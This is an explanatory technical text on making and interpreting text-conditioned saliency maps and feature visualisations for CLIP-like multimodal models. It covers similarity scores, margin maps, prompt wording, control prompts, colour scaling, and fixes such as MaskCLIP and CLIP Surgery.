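# Using text prompts to visualise what a multimodal model associates with a concept, and what such pictures can show

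## How a model compares a text with an image, and the two kinds of picture this allows

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that handles more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Many of these models can score how well a phrase fits an image, and researchers can use that score to make pictures of what the model associates with the phrase. For example, given a photograph of a ballpark and the phrase "baseball field", a researcher can compute a text-conditioned saliency map, which is a heat map of the regions that contribute to the model's response to the phrase. Without a photograph, the researcher can make a network visualisation by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it until the model scores the result as a good match for the phrase. Researchers use both kinds of picture to explain why a model classifies images well, and some go further and take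 them as signs of imagination or common sense.

Both pictures rest on the same piece of arithmetic, the comparison of a text with an image.

### From two encoders to one score

The models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers (weights) set during training. A two-encoder model contains two such networks. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a text into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A person can't interpret a single embedding by looking at it, but embeddings can be usefully compared with one another. The best-known model of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). BriVL, a model for Chinese text that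 Fei, Lu and colleagues describe in *Towards artificial general intelligence via a multimodal foundation model* (2021), has the same two-encoder design.

The comparison itself is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, write it for CLIP as

S = (F_I · F_T) / (‖F_I‖ ‖F_T‖)

where F_I is the image embedding and F_T the text embedding. The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products; the bottom line divides out the lengths of the arrows, so that only their directions count. The result, the similarity score, is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

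Before training, the arrows point in arbitrary directions. Contrastive training brings the arrows of matching images and texts together. CLIP's developers used 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. At each step, the training program takes a batch of N pairs and scores every image against every text, which gives an N × N grid. With four pairs, the grid has four true pairs on the diagonal and twelve mismatches. The model multiplies the scores by a scale, which is also learned in training and which the developers capped at 100, before turning them into probabilities. Each row gives the probability that each of the N texts belongs to a particular image. The columns do the same for the N images that could belong to a particular text. The penalty grows as the probability of the correct match falls, so training changes the weights of both encoders to raise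 the diagonal scores relative to the rest.

The training data doesn't label where anything is in an image. A caption such as "evening game at the old ballpark" is paired with the whole photograph, and the encoders are trained only to distinguish that caption from the others in the batch. If floodlights identify the right caption as well as a pitcher's mound does, the encoders can rely on the floodlights. A map of regions is therefore an attempt to recover locations that the model was never trained to report.

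The same score lets the model classify images without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Someone writes the name of each candidate class into a template, "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder produces one embedding per class. The model assigns the image to the class with the highest similarity score. In an invented example, a photograph scores 0.28 with "baseball field" and 0.24 with "football pitch". With the scale at 100, these become 28 and 24, and the usual conversion into probabilities gives the baseball field about 98%. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, describes the class embeddings as fixed classification weights. An ordinary classifier learns the weights for each class from labelled examples, but here a person can create a new set by typing new words. This freedom to type any phrase also makes pictures conditioned on text possible.

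### Patches, attention and the class token

So far we have treated the image encoder as a black box that turns an image into a single vector. To draw a heat map, we have to look at what happens inside it.

CLIP's most widely used image encoder is a vision transformer, a design from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues' *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts the image into square patches. If each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The network multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The sequence also includes a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and starts as the same learned vector for every image.

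Information moves between the items in the sequence through attention. In each layer, every item receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from all the items, including itself. The weights come from comparing the items with one another and add up to one, so an item that draws heavily on the patches of grass has less weight left for the sky. Each layer computes several of these sums in parallel, one for each attention head. A small network then processes each item separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' Base model has 12 layers and their Large model has 24. After the last layer, the vector at a patch's position contains information from the rest of the image as well as from that patch.

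After the last layer, CLIP keeps only the class token's vector and projects it into the space it shares with the text embeddings. Changing the patches' final vectors therefore doesn't change the score, so Zhao and colleagues had to go back to the layer before the last when they adapted an older gradient-based method to CLIP. CLIP also comes with an older, convolutional type of image encoder, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) explains that this encoder's final pooling step also returns only a class token.

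The class token gets all its information about the photograph from the patches in earlier layers. But the model outputs one number for the whole image, not a list of what each patch added, so a map over patches is always an inference, and different methods can give different maps. One method compares the patch vectors with the text, even though the score does not use those vectors directly. Others trace the score backwards through the layers, or cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) splits the attention layers' direct contributions to the class token into a sum with one term for each patch, layer and head.

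### A worked example with four patches

A two-dimensional example can show how a map is made and what it leaves out. In this example, a photograph has four patches: sky at the top left, stands at the top right, grass at the bottom left and the infield at the bottom right. The embedding of the text "baseball field" is (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The patch vectors below are made up.

| Patch | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
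|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | (4, −3) | (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) | 0.00 |
| Stands | (2, 0) | (6 + 0) / (5 × 2) | 0.60 |
| Grass | (0, 3) | (0 + 12) / (5 × 3) | 0.80 |
| Infield | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |

Put back in their places, the four numbers form the map:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Bottom | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) define CLIP's similarity map this way in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*. They then stretch the grid to the size of the photograph and rescale the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. In the example, the four values become 0, 0.63, 0.83 and 1, and the infield is brightest. Cosines one tenth as large would give the same colours, so the heat map no longer shows how well the phrase fits the photograph.

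The image's score comes from the class token, which the example has so far left out. Suppose, as a drastic simplification, that the token's final vector is a weighted average of the four patch vectors. If all the weight falls on the stands, the class token is (2, 0) and the image scores 0.60. Painting over the infield would then not change the score, although the infield is the brightest square on the map. If half the weight falls on the grass and half on the infield, the map stays the same, but the class token is (2, 3) and the score is 0.998, higher than that of any single patch. In a real transformer, the weights also shift when a patch changes. Li and colleagues found a further problem with real maps: CLIP's unmodified maps tend to rate the background above the object in question, which in this example would mean rating the sky above the infield.

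### Models that answer in words

A multimodal language model, the kind used in assistants that answer questions about photographs, outputs text rather than such a score. In LLaVA, an early open model described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), a CLIP image encoder produces vectors for the patches, and a learned matrix converts them into tokens of the same size as the vectors that represent words. The language model takes these visual tokens and the question as input and writes its answer one piece of text at a time. There can be fewer visual tokens than patches. Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens. Each piece of the answer has a probability that depends on the visual tokens, the question and the words already written, and the probability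 of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities, as *CompoDistill* (2025) sets out. The patches therefore reach the language model without first passing through a single class token, and a map has to explain the probability of certain words instead of the cosine it explains for CLIP.

### Where the two kinds of picture come from

Heat maps of this sort are older than CLIP, and the early ones had an advantage that CLIP's lack. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image and end with a stack of grids, each recording where one visual pattern occurs. Their networks pooled each grid over all positions and then added up the results with a separate set of weights for each class. Write f_k(x, y) for the strength of pattern k at position (x, y) and w_k for its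 weight in the class "dome". Because both steps are sums, their order does not matter, and one can weight the patterns at each position first:

M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

The values of M over all positions add up to the class score, apart from a constant that hardly affects the result. M is called a class activation map, and it directly shows how much each position contributes to the score at that last step. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. The method requires a network built to end in this way, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from existing networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

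*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed that restriction by taking the weights from gradients, which measure how much the output would change with a small change in each feature. The method could therefore explain any output for which a gradient exists, including the words of a caption or the answer to a question. The cosine between an image and a text is another such output, so the method extends easily from maps for a class to maps for a phrase. But CLIP's image encoder does not end in an average over positions, so its maps are no longer guaranteed to add up to the score.

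Network visualisation is older than either method. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an overview of the technique, credits Erhan and colleagues with the core idea in 2009. In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, how to start from random noise and gradually change the image towards what a classifier would label a banana. This did not work very well until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural photographs, for instance that neighbouring pixels should resemble each other. Such a constraint is called an image prior. They also started from existing photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer had detected, so that towers and pagodas appeared on horizons. This technique became famous as DeepDream.

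Researchers also call the method feature visualisation, and *Feature Visualization* distinguishes it from attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps. The method repeatedly computes how the target would respond to a small change in each pixel and changes the pixels accordingly, while the network's weights stay fixed. Without a prior, this produces mostly noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite the network but mean nothing to a person. In a two-encoder model, the target can be the image's similarity score with any phrase, which is how Fei and colleagues drew pictures with BriVL.

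A saliency map explains how the model compares one image with one text. A network visualisation is made for a text and has no existing image to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues noted early on that such synthesised images show the model overall and do not explain its prediction for a particular photograph. If CLIP has misclassified a photograph of a ballpark, a picture generated from noise may suggest a cause but cannot establish it.

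### Three claims that people rest on such pictures

The most modest claim is that a given region affects the score for one model, one image and one text. This is a causal claim, so supporting it requires changing the region and computing the score again, preferably alongside changes of the same size elsewhere in the image. Zhao and colleagues test their maps in a similar way. They delete or insert pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how the score changes over 100 steps. A map that highlights the car park behind the stands may look wrong but still be accurate, if the car park raised the score.

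A larger claim is that the model associates a phrase with certain visual features, such as "baseball field" with mown stripes and brown earth. This claim is about the model in general, so one photograph cannot support it, and a single picture optimised from noise is weaker evidence than it looks. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from an image classifier. One optimised image suggested that a neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When the optimisation had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description. Among real photographs, the neuron also responded to a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. A picture's contents may also come from the image prior. *Feature Visualization* warns that if a pretrained image generator supplies the natural look, it may be unclear what came from the model and what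 came from the generator. Supporting an association therefore requires repeated runs from different starting points, some way to subtract the prior, and a check on real photographs with and without the feature.

Saying that the model understands the concept is a much stronger claim. People disagree about what understanding is, but on any ordinary reading it includes telling what belongs to a thing from what merely tends to appear with it. When Mordvintsev and colleagues had a classifier draw dumbbells, the pictures included muscular arms. Their prior seems far too weak to have supplied an arm, so the result is fairly good evidence that the model associates arms with dumbbells. It is also evidence against a proper grasp of the concept, and they read it that way, guessing that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

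Fei and colleagues interpreted their own results more generously. The text "time" produced a picture containing a clock, and they called this ability to make abstract concepts concrete "a sign of learned common sense". But clocks often appear beside writing about time on the web, so a model that had learned only this association would also draw a clock. To show common sense, a model would have to handle cases where the usual association gives the wrong answer, such as a baseball field with no grass or a dumbbell alone on a shelf, using images and phrases that it could not match through learned associations alone.

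## Choosing the score, the prompt and the comparison

A text-conditioned saliency map explains one number, which the model computes from an image and one or more texts. The person making the map chooses that number, writes the texts and decides how to turn the results into colours. These choices can change the map even when the model, image and method stay the same.

### Similarity, margin or probability

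Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a ballpark a similarity score of 0.28 with "baseball field" and 0.26 with "football pitch". With the scale at 100, the probability of the baseball field is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(28 − 26)) ≈ 0.88

A difference of 0.02 is therefore enough for a fairly confident classification. A map of the raw similarity covers the whole 0.28, most of which may come from things that fit both classes, such as grass and stands. Mapping the margin, 0.28 − 0.26, isolates the difference that decided the classification.

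Invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a method splits each score into contributions from four patches:

| Patch | "baseball field" | "football pitch" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Stands | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Grass | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Infield | 0.06 | 0.02 | +0.04 |
| Total | 0.28 | 0.26 | +0.02 |

The raw map for "baseball field" is brightest on the grass, although the grass adds slightly more to the score for football. The infield contributes less than half as much as the grass to the baseball score, but it is the reason baseball scored higher than football.

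A margin map usually needs no new method. If v is the image embedding and t_A and t_B are the two text embeddings, all scaled to length 1, then

S_A − S_B = v · (t_A − t_B)

so one can put the difference between the text embeddings where a single text embedding would go. Many methods discard negative values at the end, and with those it's worth running the calculation a second time with the classes swapped. Otherwise the regions that favour the rival disappear from view.

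*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) calls an explanation of a single class pointwise and an explanation of one class against an alternative contrastive. Contrastive explanations predate most work on CLIP. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) used Grad-CAM to draw maps for the question "Why P, rather than Q?", and *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) did something similar for text classifiers by projecting the model's internal representation to keep only the features that separate two decisions. A difference alone can mislead, because +0.04 could come from 0.06 and 0.02, as it does for the infield, or from 0.02 and −0.02, and the patch counts against football only in the second case. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), which divides the margin among visual concepts instead of patches, therefore also reports each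 concept's effect on the two classes separately. With patches, the simplest equivalent is to print both raw maps beside the margin map.

The comparison also requires choosing a second class. If the model classified the image correctly, the natural choice is the class it ranked second. If it made a mistake, comparing the predicted class with the true one is usually most useful. The result applies only to the two classes compared. For example, an infield distinguishes a baseball field from a football pitch, but it may contribute nothing to the margin of "baseball field" over "softball field".

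The class probability is the classifier's final output, but it has two drawbacks as a target. First, it responds only weakly to changes in the margin when the classifier is already confident. With two classes, its gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by 100 × p × (1 − p), so the pattern is the same and only the strength differs. At 88% the multiplier is about 10.5, but if the margin were 0.10, the probability would be 99.995% and the multiplier less than 0.005. Masking has the same problem. If covering the infield cut the margin from 0.10 to 0.06, the probability would fall only to 99.75%, and the infield would seem hardly to matter. Second, with more classes, the gradient compares the chosen class with an average of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, so adding "cricket ground" to the list can change the map for "baseball field".

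The margin is usually the best target for explaining a classification. Probability makes sense when something depends on the probability itself, such as an alarm that goes off at 90%. Raw similarity suits a task with no competing text, such as an image search that ranks photographs by their similarity to one query.

### How much the wording matters

The text can be a bare class name, a name in a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", or an average over many templates. To average, one computes an embedding for each prompt, takes the mean and scales it back to length 1. *MADPromptS* (Caldeira, Boutros and Damer, 2025) reports that CLIP's developers wrote 80 templates for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and that averaging raised accuracy there by 3.5 percentage points.

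A map meant to explain a classifier should use exactly the text the classifier used, down to the punctuation. Caldeira and colleagues used CLIP to detect face morphs, which are images that blend two people's faces to fool identity checks. Adding a full stop to both prompts cut the average error rate from 15.79% to 14.33%. The effect evidently depends on the images, since nearly all of the gain came from one of the six test sets, where the error fell from 32.9% to 24.5%, and on three of the others it rose slightly.

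Swapping a word for its synonym can also change the result. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (Deka, Sethi and Ali, 2026) used an object detector to mark the people in 263 photographs, then used CLIP to pick the box that best matched a prompt. "A person" and "a human" led to different boxes in 17% of the photographs, although the cosine between the two text embeddings was 0.94. Some photographs contained only one box, so the rate must be higher among photographs with several boxes. Across six prompts, CLIP picked an average of 2.11 different boxes per photograph, but this is weaker evidence about synonyms because the prompts included "a woman" and "a boy with a hat". Picking a single box also exaggerates small changes, because when two people score almost the same, a tiny shift in the scores can change which box CLIP picks, while a heat map over the same photograph might hardly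 change.

Work on segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, comes closer to heat maps. Jang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement*, compared templates on specialised images, including medical scans and aerial photographs, with a segmentation model built on CLIP. They scored the overlap with hand-drawn regions, where 100 would be perfect:

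| Text used | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| The model's usual template | 35.26 |
| Average over 14 templates | 34.74 |
| Best single template for each dataset | 38.20 |

Averaging changed little overall, but it lowered the medical score from 29.52 to 25.11 and raised the score for aerial and satellite images from 35.64 to 37.66. Jang and colleagues needed the hand-drawn regions to find the best template for each dataset, and someone making a saliency map seldom has them. In *FLOSS*, Benigmim, Fahes and colleagues (2025) tried CLIP's 80 templates one at a time on street scenes. For every class, at least one template beat the average of all 80, but a template that did well on one class could do badly on another. We should expect at least one template to beat the average when there are 80 to try and the right answers are available, so this is weak evidence against averaging but better evidence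 that no single wording is neutral.

If a method is linear in the text embedding, as a plain gradient map is before it discards negative values, the map for an averaged prompt is the average of the maps for the separate prompts, apart from a constant factor. Regions that appear in the map for only one wording therefore become fainter. Deka and colleagues argue that averaging favours generic regions for this reason, and they show cases where it moved CLIP's box from a whole person to part of one. But they did not score the boxes against hand-made annotations, so it is unclear how often this happens.

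The most direct evidence about heat maps comes from Caldeira and colleagues, who traced the similarity score back through CLIP's image encoder. The prompt for a morph highlighted the mouth and jawline, where blending often leaves traces, and the prompt for a genuine photograph gave a clearly different map. The eye region was brighter when they averaged over prompts with identity words such as "elderly" and "blonde" than when they averaged over prompts with words for pose or appearance. But they compared the maps by eye, and each map was an average over a whole dataset, so the study doesn't show how much the map of a single photograph changes when "person" becomes "human" in the prompt.

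Anyone making a map can check this for their own image with a handful of rewordings. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), which studies image search, offers a realistic list of spelling mistakes, changes of case, keyword-style queries and paraphrases. The correlation between the patch values of two maps roughly measures how well they agree. If the infield is bright for "baseball field" and dim for "baseball diamond", the map describes the model's response to a phrase and can't be presented as its picture of the concept.

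### The predicted class or the true one

A map for the predicted class is meant to show what led to the prediction, while a map for the true class shows which regions match the right answer, whether or not the model gave it. The two maps are the same when the model is right, so they are easy to confuse.

In *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision–Language Learning*, Bappy, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a two-encoder model on medical images and compared its heat maps with those of four other models. In their classification examples, the prompt always describes the true class, for instance "Fundus photograph showing proliferative diabetic retinopathy", even if the model predicted something else. Each map also explains only one prompt, although the classifier may have averaged several. They conclude that such a map shows the response to a chosen reference class and does not necessarily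 explain the predicted class or the full decision.

On the retinopathy benchmark that this example comes from, the four comparison models reach balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.38 to 0.46. For many of its images, then, a map for the true class explains an answer the model didn't give. The map could highlight a lesion even though the model's diagnosis was wrong, and a reader who didn't know which text produced the map would probably assume the diagnosis was right.

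In another group of examples from Bappy and colleagues, the map is further removed from the classifier's decision. The classifier is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the image embeddings alone, and it never receives any text. They introduced the phrase "pituitary, medical image" only to draw the map. The map shows which regions match that phrase, but the probe may have relied on something else. To explain the probe, one would have to trace its own class score back to the patches.

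### Control prompts

A convincing map for "baseball field" is hard to interpret without comparing it to maps for texts that should give different results. These control prompts take little extra work because the photograph and the method stay the same.

An empty string is the simplest control. CLIP's text encoder produces an embedding even for an empty string, so a map can still be drawn. If a region is bright for both the empty string and "baseball field", the phrase is probably not what makes it bright. Li and colleagues used this control to study stray bright spots on CLIP's maps.

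Naming an absent object tests whether the map can come out blank. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the word "toy" highlighted all three toys in a photograph, and adding a colour narrowed the map to the right one. In another photograph, which contained nothing white, the map for "white" highlighted nothing. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often the method succeeds. Trying both a remote object and a likely one is sensible, say "submarine" and "cricket bat" for the ballpark, because a map that highlights nothing for "submarine" may still highlight the players' hands for "cricket bat".

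A rival class is a more demanding comparison because it looks much like the class in question. *CASE* (2025) changes only the class label and measures how many of the highest-ranked features the two maps of the same image share. On a grid of 196 patches, two unrelated selections of 20 patches would share about two by chance. If the maps for "baseball field" and "football pitch" share 18, they mostly show what the two classes have in common, or what the method highlights for any text. The margin map from earlier in this section helps with the first possibility, and the empty string helps with the second. *CASE* also proposes subtracting the parts of the gradient that a class shares with the classes it is often confused with.

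Reordering the words in a prompt tests whether the map depends on how the words relate. "A player behind a fence" and "a fence behind a player" contain the same words but describe different scenes. If their maps match and their similarity scores are nearly equal, this suggests that the model makes little use of word order, in which case the maps should match. If the maps match but the scores clearly differ, the method has missed something that affected the output. Using any of these controls as a pass-or-fail test requires a threshold and many images, so that use is covered later with the tests of faithfulness.

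### Turning values into colours

Min-max scaling, the usual last step that stretches each map to run from 0 to 1, can undo the work of a control prompt. It replaces each patch value x with

(x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Take four patch similarities for an object that is absent from the photograph, and four for an object that is present in the last patch:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
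|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, raw | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Present, raw | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Absent, min-max | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Present, min-max | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Absent, shared scale | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Present, shared scale | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

After min-max scaling, both maps peak at 1, and the map for the absent object has more bright area. Every map peaks at 1 under this scaling unless it is completely flat, in which case the formula divides by zero. The shared scale runs from 0.18 to 0.30, the lowest and highest values across both maps, and shows that the maps differ only in the last patch.

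It is therefore better to use the same colour limits for all the maps being compared, including controls, and to print the raw similarity score beside each map. If a single extreme patch stretches the shared scale until everything else looks dark, one can cap the scale at a lower value, as long as one states the cap in the caption. A margin map needs limits equally far from zero, with a different colour on each side, so that the colours show the signs and relative sizes of the values for the grass (−0.01) and the infield (+0.04).

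A shared scale works for one model, but different models can spread their similarity scores over different ranges. Bappy and colleagues warn that the colours in their five-model comparison do not form a common numerical scale. Their figures also blend the heat map evenly with the image. This is a common way to show where the bright patches lie, but it mixes the photograph's colours with the map's. Including a second copy of the map without the photograph avoids this. For the ballpark, the caption could read: "A photo of a baseball field." minus "A photo of a football pitch."; scores 0.28 and 0.26; colour limits −0.04 and +0.04.

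## Reading a map from patch similarities

The four-patch example used the simplest kind of text-conditioned saliency map, the cosine similarity between each patch's vector and the text embedding. Computing it takes one pass through the network and no gradients. With unmodified CLIP, the maps are wrong in a fairly regular way, and researchers have learned a good deal about how the model works by trying to fix them.

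### The plain map

CLIP itself discards the patches' final vectors. To make use of them, one puts each patch through the two steps that CLIP reserves for the class token, a normalisation of the vector's entries and the learned projection P into the shared space:

s_i = cos(P · norm(z_i), t)

Here z_i is the final vector of patch i and t is the text embedding. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) follows this procedure and then enlarges the grid to the size of the image by blending neighbouring values. The blending makes the map look more detailed than it is. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, CLIP's vision transformers produce grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 16 by 16 patches, so a distant outfielder may share a patch with the fence behind him.

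Li and colleagues measured how inverted such maps are using score contrast, which is the average brightness inside a hand-drawn outline of the object minus the average brightness outside it. A negative value means that the background is brighter. They tested five of CLIP's image encoders on four datasets, and all twenty values were negative, from −9.90% to −27.88%. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) found the same pattern in photographs where each text describes one particular object. Of the 576 patches in an image, those on the described object ranked near the bottom in similarity to the text.

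Reversing the similarities helps when a map is upside down. Li and colleagues compared the original map with a reversed one, called RCLIP, on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects. Reversal raised the mean intersection over union from 17.36% to 37.36%. This measure is the area shared by the bright region and the outline, divided by the area that either covers. *AnchorPrune* (2026) uses reversed similarities as a first step in deciding which image patches to pass on to the language model in LLaVA. When it kept 64 patches, the score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a photograph, was 85.8 with reversed similarities and 80.2 with the original ones.

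Reversing a map is useful, but the result is a strange explanation, because a reversed map for "baseball field" is brightest where the patch vector least resembles the phrase.

The cause is probably in the last attention layer. There, three learned matrices turn each item in the sequence into a query, a key and a value. The attention weight one item gives another depends on how well its query matches the other's key, and its output is the weighted sum of the values. Only the class token's output leaves the network, so training shaped how the class token's query matches the keys but did not optimise the patches' queries. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, give this as the reason CLIP's unmodified patch vectors work so poorly. The final vector at the infield may therefore mix values from the sky and the stands, in proportions that training never corrected. Li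 and colleagues found that the highest-scoring patch in each map often attended to regions showing something else.

### Bright spots that appear for any phrase

Another fault of plain maps is that small bright spots appear in places unrelated to the text. To find out where these come from, Li and colleagues drew maps for an empty string, which reaches the text encoder as only a start marker and an end marker. The spots appeared in much the same places as in the maps for real labels.

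The spots may come from an effect described in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023). The paper mainly studies DINOv2, an image model trained without text, in which a few patches (2.37% in the model measured) had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches sat mostly in uniform background and closely resembled their neighbours, so the model could discard their content and lose little information.

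Two tests indicated what the long vectors contained. A simple classifier trained to recover a patch's position from its vector was right 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches and 22.8% for long ones. But a classifier that identified the type of aircraft in a photograph from a single patch vector was right 17.1% of the time with an ordinary patch and 79.1% with a long one. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model uses uninformative patches as scratch space, replacing their local content with information about the whole image. They eliminate the long patch vectors by training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image.

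CLIP-like models do this too. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long vectors in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, to a few neurons. By copying those neurons' activity elsewhere, they could move the scratch space around the image, or out of it into an added, untrained token. Moving it out left zero-shot accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off instead reduced accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the scratch space, but it doesn't have to be inside the image.

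The connection with the empty-string spots is plausible but unproven. In its favour, *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that CLIP's abnormal patch vectors are almost identical wherever they occur, with cosines above 0.98 between different positions, layers and images. They behave like a constant that the model adds to every image, which could well produce the same spot whatever the phrase. However, a cosine ignores length, so a long vector brightens a map only if it also points in an unusual direction. The spots also appear with CLIP's convolutional encoders, which have no sequence of patches to use as scratch space before the final pooling step. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), which repeated much of the original study, also found patches that drew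 heavy attention without having long vectors.

Something similar could help explain why the background as a whole scores so high. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) examined an ordinary image classifier and found that the highest-scoring patches were mostly background. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not hurt the classifier's accuracy. The paper attributes this to information about the object spreading into the background during training. The experiment used no text, but it shows that a patch can score very highly inside a model even when the model can classify the image without that patch's pixels.

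### Keeping only the value vectors

Zhou, Loy and Dai's own method, MaskCLIP, skips the untrained part of the last layer. In CLIP's convolutional encoder, the last step computes the image embedding as

F(Σ_i a_i v_i) = Σ_i a_i F(v_i)

where v_i is the value vector at position i, a_i is the attention weight it receives, and F is a linear layer. The two sides are equal because F is linear and the weights add up to one. The right-hand side shows that the image embedding is a weighted average of the vectors F(v_i), which already lie in the space shared with the texts. MaskCLIP drops the queries and keys and compares each F(v_i) with the text. A vision transformer works in nearly the same way, except that it also adds each item's earlier vector to the result.

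On PASCAL Context, where each pixel is assigned one of 59 classes, this raised the vision transformer's mean overlap from 9.0% to 21.7%. On COCO Stuff, with 171 classes, it rose from 4.3% to 12.5%. The change requires no training. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* notes that MaskCLIP's value path remains a common reference point in segmentation work.

MaskCLIP has an advantage over the plain map as an explanation because its value vectors feed into the score. But it leaves out the weights a_i. If the infield's value vector fits "baseball field" perfectly but the class token gives it a weight of zero, the infield is bright on the map even though it contributes nothing to the score at that step. Competition among classes can also mislead. PASCAL Context has no class for teddy bears, and MaskCLIP labelled a teddy bear "bedclothes", presumably because that was the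 closest name on the list.

### CLIP Surgery

Li and colleagues' remedy, CLIP Surgery, changes three things and trains nothing. It starts with attention. The ordinary calculation for all items at once is

softmax(s · QKᵀ) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, s is a scale, and softmax turns each row of matches into weights that add up to one. CLIP Surgery replaces it with

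softmax(s · VVᵀ) V

CLIP Surgery averages each patch's value vector with similar ones from other patches. A patch of infield usually resembles itself most, then the rest of the infield, so its new vector still represents what is in that patch. MaskCLIP uses each patch's value vector without this averaging.

The next change concerns the feed-forward networks, the small networks that process each item separately after attention. Li and colleagues compared the output of every attention step and every feed-forward step with the text embeddings of the correct labels. The feed-forward outputs were further from the correct labels, and the last one had a cosine of only 0.12 with them, well below what the finished image embedding has with wrong labels. They wanted to leave these steps out, but deleting them from the network would give the later layers inputs unlike anything they had received in training.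 So the original network runs unchanged, and a second path collects the results of the new attention alongside it. If x_i is the original network's input to block i and A is the new attention, the second path starts at block d and computes

x̂_(d+1) = A(x_d) + x_d

x̂_(i+1) = A(x_i) + x̂_i for every later block

The map comes from the final x̂. Li and colleagues start at d = 7. Varying this starting value from 1 to 10 on COCO 2017 changed the score contrast by 0.42 percentage points, so the choice hardly matters.

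The last change removes whatever a patch has in common with every class. The published version subtracts products of individual vector entries, and adding those up gives

S′(i, t) = S(i, t) − (1/N) Σ_u w_u S(i, u)

where S(i, t) is the similarity of patch i with text t, and the sum runs over all N class names u. The weights w_u average one and are somewhat larger for classes that fit the whole image well. With the published setting they vary little. A class with a similarity score of 0.28 gets about 1.2 times the weight of a class at 0.18, so the subtraction is close to a plain average. Invented numbers with equal weights show the effect on a spot in the sky:

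| Patch | "baseball field" | "bus" | "cat" | Average | "baseball field" after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky (spot) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Grass | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Infield | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The sky is the brightest patch for "baseball field" before the subtraction and the darkest afterwards. The subtraction takes the same amount off every class at a given patch, so it changes the order of the patches within a map but not the order of the classes at each patch. The result is a contrastive map in which the rival is the average of the class list, so the map depends on which classes are listed. Adding "football pitch" and "cricket ground" would take more off the grass than "bus" and "cat" do. For a single text without a class list, Li and colleagues subtract the features of the empty string instead.

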